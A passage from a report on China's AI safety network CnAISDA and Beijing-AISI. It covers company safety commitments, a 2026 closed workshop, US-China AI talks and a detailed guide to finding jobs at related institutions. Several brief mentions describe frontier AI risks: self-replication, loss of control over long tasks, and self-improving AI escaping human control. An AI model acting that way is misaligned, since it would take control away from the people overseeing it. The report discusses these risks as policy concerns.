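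CAICT led the revision, which CnAISDA's members issued together. The first five promises did not change. In the sixth, companies now promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. It no longer mentions AI agents or robots, and it does not define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise commits companies to take part in international discussions on safety.

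Accounts of who signed the revised text conflict. AI Frontiers reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round". Concordia AI found a new website listing five additional signatories: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. Concordia AI added these to the original 17, for a total of 22 that would still include DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right if the original companies had so far signed only the 2024 version. In that case, DeepSeek's absence would be weak evidence that it had abandoned its promises, and the total of 22 would not prove that every company had accepted the new wording.

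The promises are also weaker than CnAISDA's own proposals in Paris. Companies that signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 had to define the level of risk at which they would act. The Chinese promises put less emphasis on such thresholds. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the promises, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to reveal much about any one company. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025.

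At the same conference, Shanghai AI Lab, a member institution, worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework with red lines and early warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 models against them, partly with the British institute's software. The framework is the closest yet to the thresholds in CnAISDA's initiative, but it came from a laboratory with its own researchers and funding, not from the association itself.

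### The closed workshop of July 2026

A year later, CnAISDA returned to the conference with a smaller, more technical event, a closed-door workshop on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on the evening of 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, including delegation members from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

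Yao presented new safety benchmarks and automated evaluations from a Tsinghua team and described three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarking. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety measures are. Participants then discussed evaluation methods, whether countries could recognise one another's standards, and what AI safety institutes should do.

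Institutes would have to settle these subjects first to form a working partnership. I-AIIG did not report any agreement or joint test, and outsiders have little to judge because the meeting was closed. The guest list is more useful evidence, since it shows that CnAISDA could still bring British and American visitors together with Chinese evaluators when relations between the governments were difficult.

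### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Two days before the workshop, China founded a much larger international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in the same city. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 conference. It began on 16 July 2026 with 29 member countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

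The new intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai has so far not displaced CnAISDA, even though CnAISDA is a network with no staff. CnAISDA held its workshop as planned, and I-AIIG's account afterwards still described the network as representing China to foreign safety institutes. The two bodies also have different purposes. Governments join the new organisation, and the official 2025 announcement put cooperation on innovation and help for poorer countries ahead of governance. CnAISDA brings together research institutions, and its natural counterparts are the technical institutes of countries such as Britain and Singapore.

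The new organisation is only a few months old, and it could still make CnAISDA less important by drawing away officials' attention and money. Xi opened the 2026 conference by pledging 5,000 places in AI training over five years, the sort of programme that suits the new organisation better than a network of safety experts. AI Frontiers had already observed in 2025 that China's AI diplomacy was turning towards spreading the technology abroad.

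### The dialogue with the United States

CnAISDA has no visible part in the official talks between China and the United States. Trump and Xi agreed on a government dialogue about AI in May 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led trade talks in New York on 20 September at which the two sides also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (The two governments had held a separate AI dialogue in 2024.)

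At the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). As of the 17th, the November round had not yet taken place and neither government had announced who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

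CnAISDA would be an odd choice for an incident channel, which needs people on duty who can pass a warning quickly to someone with the power to act. Sheehan's list of likely Chinese participants is made up of government departments: the NDRC for AI policy in general, the internet regulator for testing, and the science, industry and foreign ministries for their own subjects. The Chinese delegation in 2024 was similar. CnAISDA's experts could still advise these departments, and CAICT could contribute through its ministry. According to Sheehan, the Chinese experts best able to talk to Americans often have little power at home.

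### A gain for safety advocates or a diplomatic platform

Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA's creation as a significant victory for the scientists and policy advisers who had warned about catastrophic risk for years. It gave them an officially approved platform, which they used to put "existential risks" into a document that China's leading AI institutions presented abroad. The Politburo also showed signs of concern in April 2025, when the official summary of its study session on AI called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response". Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have influenced this.

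The evidence for that influence is thin. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. He has since warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, so the leadership was also hearing such concerns from outside the network.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Sheehan's later account of the founding makes this more convincing. Foreign contacts had told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Chinese safety advocates then pressed the government to create one. On this account, the advocates wanted more work on safety, while the government wanted access, which a network could provide with very few resources.

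CnAISDA's record since then fits the diplomatic explanation better. Its known activities are conferences, statements and meetings with foreigners, and its one domestic product, the company commitments, began as a CAICT project before CnAISDA existed. Yao, Xue and their colleagues have personally gained a stronger position from which to argue for testing and regulation. AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that a domestic role for CnAISDA would be better evidence that China's leaders take frontier risks seriously, but by late 2026 they had not publicly given it one.

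## Finding work in or through the two bodies in 2026

Neither body appears to have publicly advertised a job in late 2026. Beijing-AISI may fill posts through its own website or personal contacts, and CnAISDA has invited people to express interest. The documented openings are at the universities, laboratories and companies around them, and most are for students or people with technical degrees.

### Beijing-AISI and Zeng Yi's laboratories

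Beijing-AISI probably has little need to advertise jobs because it takes most of its people from Zeng's other groups. Its legal form does not explain the lack of advertisements. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is also a "new-type" research organisation with city support, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and it posts vacancies on its website. One of them, *R-06 Multi-agent Systems Research Scientist*, asks for a doctorate and strong publications at leading conferences.

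ForesightSafety Bench supports this, because only one of its 21 authors, Shuai Yang, lists the institute as their only affiliation. Eight of the 21, including Zeng and the first author, Haibo Tong, also list the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where CASIA's graduate students study. Most of the seven besides Zeng are probably students, although professors use this affiliation too.

Doctoral students also work on policy. The writing group for the World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led included seven people from the same university. *Team*, the staff page of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (Zeng's centre at CASIA), lists three of them as doctoral candidates. The centre also has a master's student and a research intern.

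Graduate study under Zeng or a close colleague therefore looks like the most common way in. The author list does not show who pays each person or whether the Beijing-AISI affiliation came with a job, and it leaves out anyone who does only administrative or advisory work. The affiliations are also an unreliable guide to employers. Lu Enmeng and Fan Jinyu do not list CASIA on the paper, but the ethics centre's undated page lists both as CASIA research engineers. A third engineer there, Zizhe Ruan, is the only author who does not list Beijing-AISI. These three cases suggest that the wider group has some staff jobs for people who are neither students nor professors.

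CASIA admits doctoral students every year and has separate admissions for master's and international students. According to its doctoral admissions page, *博士招生*, it published the prospectus for 2025 entry in October 2024, the results of its eligibility checks in December and the assessment schedule in February. If CASIA has kept to this calendar, the prospectus for 2027 entry should already be out.

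An undated profile on the academic directory X-MOL, *曾毅*, lists the subjects in which Zeng takes students: brain-inspired intelligence, computational models of cognition, and the philosophy and ethics of AI. The university's philosophy department also lists Zeng as a professor, so a student without an engineering degree might have a chance. Zeng may have moved to Renmin University, so applicants may want to ask where he now supervises students.

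Psychology students have another option at Beijing Normal University, which co-founded the superalignment laboratory that Zeng directs. The laboratory aims to train AI safety specialists, and Liu Chao Lab lists two professors there who supervise doctoral students and one who supervises master's students.

The best evidence of openings for people with a doctorate dates from June 2023, when CASIA advertised in English for professors and postdoctoral fellows in fields that included brain-inspired AI. It asked applicants for a CV and three publications (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Talent of Artificial Intelligence Wanted at Institute of Automation*, 2023). The advertisement doesn't show that CASIA has a safety post now.

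In April 2026 the Computer Network Information Center, another of the Academy's institutes in Beijing, advertised for *AI Security Interns (On-site, ≥5 Months) & Prospective Masters Students* (2026), with a deadline of 1 June 2027. A parallel notice, *Prospective PhD or Postdoctoral Researcher in AI Security* (2026), is open until 28 June. Neither has an obvious link to Zeng's group, and "AI security" could mean protecting systems from hackers rather than studying catastrophic risk. Still, applicants can send a CV for either now, while Beijing-AISI has no known way to apply.

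RealAI, one of Beijing-AISI's partner companies, hires engineers. According to its 2025 graduate recruitment notice (RealAI, 2025), it sells AI safety products and specialised language models to ministries, state-owned firms and other clients. One advertised job was to integrate and optimise the company's language models, and another covered data security, content moderation and detecting AI-generated images and video. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's list of research assistant posts for that year, *2025年北京市科研助理岗位开发及发布情况汇总表（第三批）*, shows three places for the language-model job. These jobs offer useful engineering experience, but the duties have little to do with loss of control or other extreme risks.

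### The CnAISDA listing

The only recruitment notice for CnAISDA itself is on the website of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It has two undated versions. The short one, *Expression of Interest to join*, invites interest in "volunteering, an internship, or in research collaboration" in Beijing. It does not mention pay, a deadline or a specific project.

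The longer version advertises "competitive compensation and benefits" and access to advanced resources. It also calls the organisation the "China Artificial Intelligence and Security Institute (CAISI)", which is not CnAISDA's name. According to a note at the bottom of Effective Altruism's page, the text was generated by AI. The AI probably expanded a very short notice with phrases common in job advertisements, so the mention of pay is almost no evidence that the jobs are paid.

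The short version is more believable, because a network with no visible staff or budget could still accept volunteers and put researchers in touch with its members. Answering it takes little effort, but anyone who gets a reply should find out which institution would host them, whether it can pay them and support a visa, and who would supervise the work.

### Jobs at CnAISDA's member institutions

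CnAISDA relies on staff from its member institutions. For example, three of the four co-hosts of the July 2026 workshop were Tsinghua units, and the fourth was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. The named speakers came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. A post at a member institution does not guarantee a role in such events, but a junior person seems unlikely to get a role without such a post.

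Shanghai AI Lab has the best-documented recruitment. Its campaign for 2026 graduates offered more than 100 positions in algorithms, engineering, products, operations, client solutions and support. Applications opened on 20 August 2025, and the selection process included a written test and three or four interviews. The notice, *上海人工智能实验室 2026届全球校招开启*, treats Chinese and overseas graduates alike and seeks "firm believers" in artificial general intelligence. Its examples of research areas include large models and reinforcement learning, but not safety. The laboratory's worldwide campaign two months earlier did include "trustworthy AI", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). Most of the jobs are in building AI, so someone who wants safety work there is better off applying to a particular team.

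CAICT offers perhaps the widest range of relevant work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits it with all three functions of a safety institute. CAICT is also linked to both bodies, as a member of CnAISDA and through Wei Kai, Zeng's deputy at Beijing-AISI. Much of its work is for a ministry, so a new employee may spend more time on industry standards than on frontier risks.

The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (I-AIIG) is a better fit for people interested in diplomacy and policy. The institute says its team includes researchers, "young professionals" and doctoral candidates, and that it held a session on AI governance alongside the UN General Assembly in 2026. It has its own postdoctoral fellows and others through Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, but its postdoctoral page shows no open call.

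An undated BAAI notice on Tsinghua's careers site lists openings for algorithm, software and research engineers and a project management assistant, and gives an address for applications. None of the job titles refers to safety. An older text, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, says BAAI once advertised for researchers with experience in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An applicant would need to ask whether BAAI still has such jobs.

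The Alignment and Interaction Research Lab at Peking University works on AI alignment and publishes on the risks of advanced systems. For established academics, the university's AI institute advertised tenure-track and research-only posts internationally in 2020. The listed fields included AI governance, with ethics and law as part of it.

### Advice from 80,000 Hours

The most detailed guide to this kind of work is *China-related AI safety and governance*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The guide lists Beijing-AISI among places to do governance research. It recommends the path only for people with a good personal fit, and labels its review "based on a shallow investigation".

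The guide includes updates from 2026, but it dates CnAISDA's founding to 2024 and still names Google Brain as a leading laboratory, although Google merged it into Google DeepMind in 2023. Its general advice is probably more reliable than its details about specific employers.

For governance jobs at Chinese think tanks and universities, the guide says graduates of top Chinese universities such as Peking, Tsinghua and Renmin have the best chances. Employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy helps further. For technical research, it recommends a leading graduate school, papers at top conferences and experience at a major AI company or laboratory, in any country.

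Strong Mandarin and familiarity with Chinese culture are nearly essential for jobs based in China. According to the guide, there are few formal citizenship requirements outside jobs that need a security clearance, but citizenship seems to matter most in work close to the Chinese government, including governance research at state-backed institutes. It matters less in technical research, where China has been trying to attract more foreigners, and usually not at all in work on cooperation between China and the West.

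80,000 Hours argues for this path mainly because managing advanced AI may require unprecedented international coordination, and very few people work on it. It estimates that about 100 people worldwide were working full-time on AI coordination between China and the West as of 2021. If so, one more capable person could make a significant difference. But a field that small also has few employers, so the work may be hard to get. 80,000 Hours adds that knowledge of China is useful in many other careers if this one fails.

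80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. To have a large impact, someone would need to be in a position to influence an important decision, have the judgement to improve it, and be working on a problem that is serious, solvable and unlikely to resolve on its own. The guide still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if all these conditions were met. People could also do harm, for example by acting alone in a delicate negotiation or by helping a company build more powerful systems faster.

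### The costs of a state-affiliated employer

These jobs are attractive partly because of their government ties. 80,000 Hours says Chinese think tanks often have a more direct route to policymakers than Western ones. The ties also bring supervision, which applies to all of CnAISDA's members, according to DigiChina. A city bureau oversees Beijing-AISI.

It is unclear how far this limits what researchers can publish. Neither DigiChina nor 80,000 Hours describes a case in which one of these institutions suppressed critical work. Beijing-AISI has published poor safety scores for Chinese models, so its staff can evidently criticise companies' products, but we can't tell from this whether they could criticise government policy. A candidate could ask who approves papers before publication and whether anyone has had to withdraw one.

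Some drawbacks appear only when a person wants to leave China. The United States has increased its scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds. Since September 2020, Britain has required Chinese students, among others, to pass security vetting before postgraduate study in AI. 80,000 Hours does not say how often either country refuses people, or how much a connection with a particular institute affects the decision.

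Westerners who take these routes may have trouble with security clearances. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US clearance harder to get. But the Boren Awards, which fund language study for people who want to work in the US government, list China as a preferred destination. 80,000 Hours thinks work for an organisation affiliated with the Chinese government would probably cause more difficulty than work for a foreign news outlet. Both bodies and nearly all the employers described here are closer to the first kind of employer.

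Another problem with BAAI is that it is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. Sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules generally requires a licence. The listing does not forbid people to work at BAAI or put individual employees on the list. But an employee who brought controlled software or technical data from a previous job could break the rules, so anyone in that position needs legal advice.

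80,000 Hours warns that a job at BAAI might restrict later work on projects with American partners. It does not give this warning about Beijing-AISI, but the United States can add organisations to the list at any time, so applicants may want to check the current version. BAAI is also a founding member of CnAISDA, so a joint project could involve a listed organisation even if the researcher's own employer is not listed.

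### Three illustrative cases

For a Chinese third-year undergraduate studying machine learning in Beijing who wants to work on evaluations, the most direct route to Beijing-AISI is a graduate place at CASIA. The student could prepare by running the public ForesightSafety Bench on newer models and sending the results to Zeng's group.

Tsinghua University is a good alternative. Its *AI Theory Group* takes undergraduate interns and accepts students directly into a doctorate from their third year. It asks for a CV and a 15-minute presentation. The group studies language and reasoning models rather than safety specifically, so a student interested in safety might prefer a group at the College of AI whose subjects include the "safety and alignment of large models", according to Tsinghua University's *Research Groups*. Andrew Yao heads that college, so the student would be close to CnAISDA's leading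 figures.

If the student would rather do a doctorate in Britain or the United States, it makes sense to look into vetting before choosing an internship. An internship at BAAI could be good training but could also complicate later work with American partners.

**A Chinese policy graduate** with a humanities degree and a master's in public policy benefits from citizenship but is at a disadvantage in technical training. CAICT and I-AIIG are the obvious targets, but a postdoctoral post at I-AIIG requires a doctorate. A doctorate in AI ethics with Zeng could lead to work on policy reports, which Zeng's students already help to write. Employers prefer engineers, so a machine learning course or practical work on evaluations would help in the meantime.

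This graduate should also look beyond the two bodies. Tencent and Alibaba have their own policy research institutes, and DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel", which needs legal training. Concordia AI advertised for a part-time researcher on AI and biological risks, with a deadline of 9 November 2025. The post required at least 70% of the year in its Beijing office, according to Effective Altruism's *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*. Neither Beijing-AISI nor CnAISDA has publicly offered a specific job like this on a catastrophic risk.

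Among foreign researchers who speak Mandarin, technical researchers have a better chance of a job in China than policy specialists. The K visa, which China launched in October 2025, lets foreign science and engineering professionals work there with more flexibility and stay longer. Visa holders still have to find a job themselves, and a policy specialist may not qualify. A machine-learning researcher could try Shanghai AI Lab or ask about postdoctoral posts at CASIA.

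For someone earlier in their career, 80,000 Hours suggests a scholarship at Tsinghua's Schwarzman College or Peking University's Yenching Academy. Either would provide time in China and contacts at a CnAISDA member institution. Schwarzman is particularly close to CnAISDA because Xue Lan leads the college, but neither scholarship includes work with CnAISDA.

Policy researchers may do better to keep a job abroad and collaborate from there. All five "collaborating fellows" at Zeng's ethics centre, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, have foreign affiliations. They are established academics, so a younger researcher would more likely start as a China analyst at a think tank such as the Carnegie Endowment or the Centre for the Governance of AI. Before accepting a post at a Chinese state-backed institute, anyone who might later want a government job should ask people in the relevant agencies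 how they would view it.
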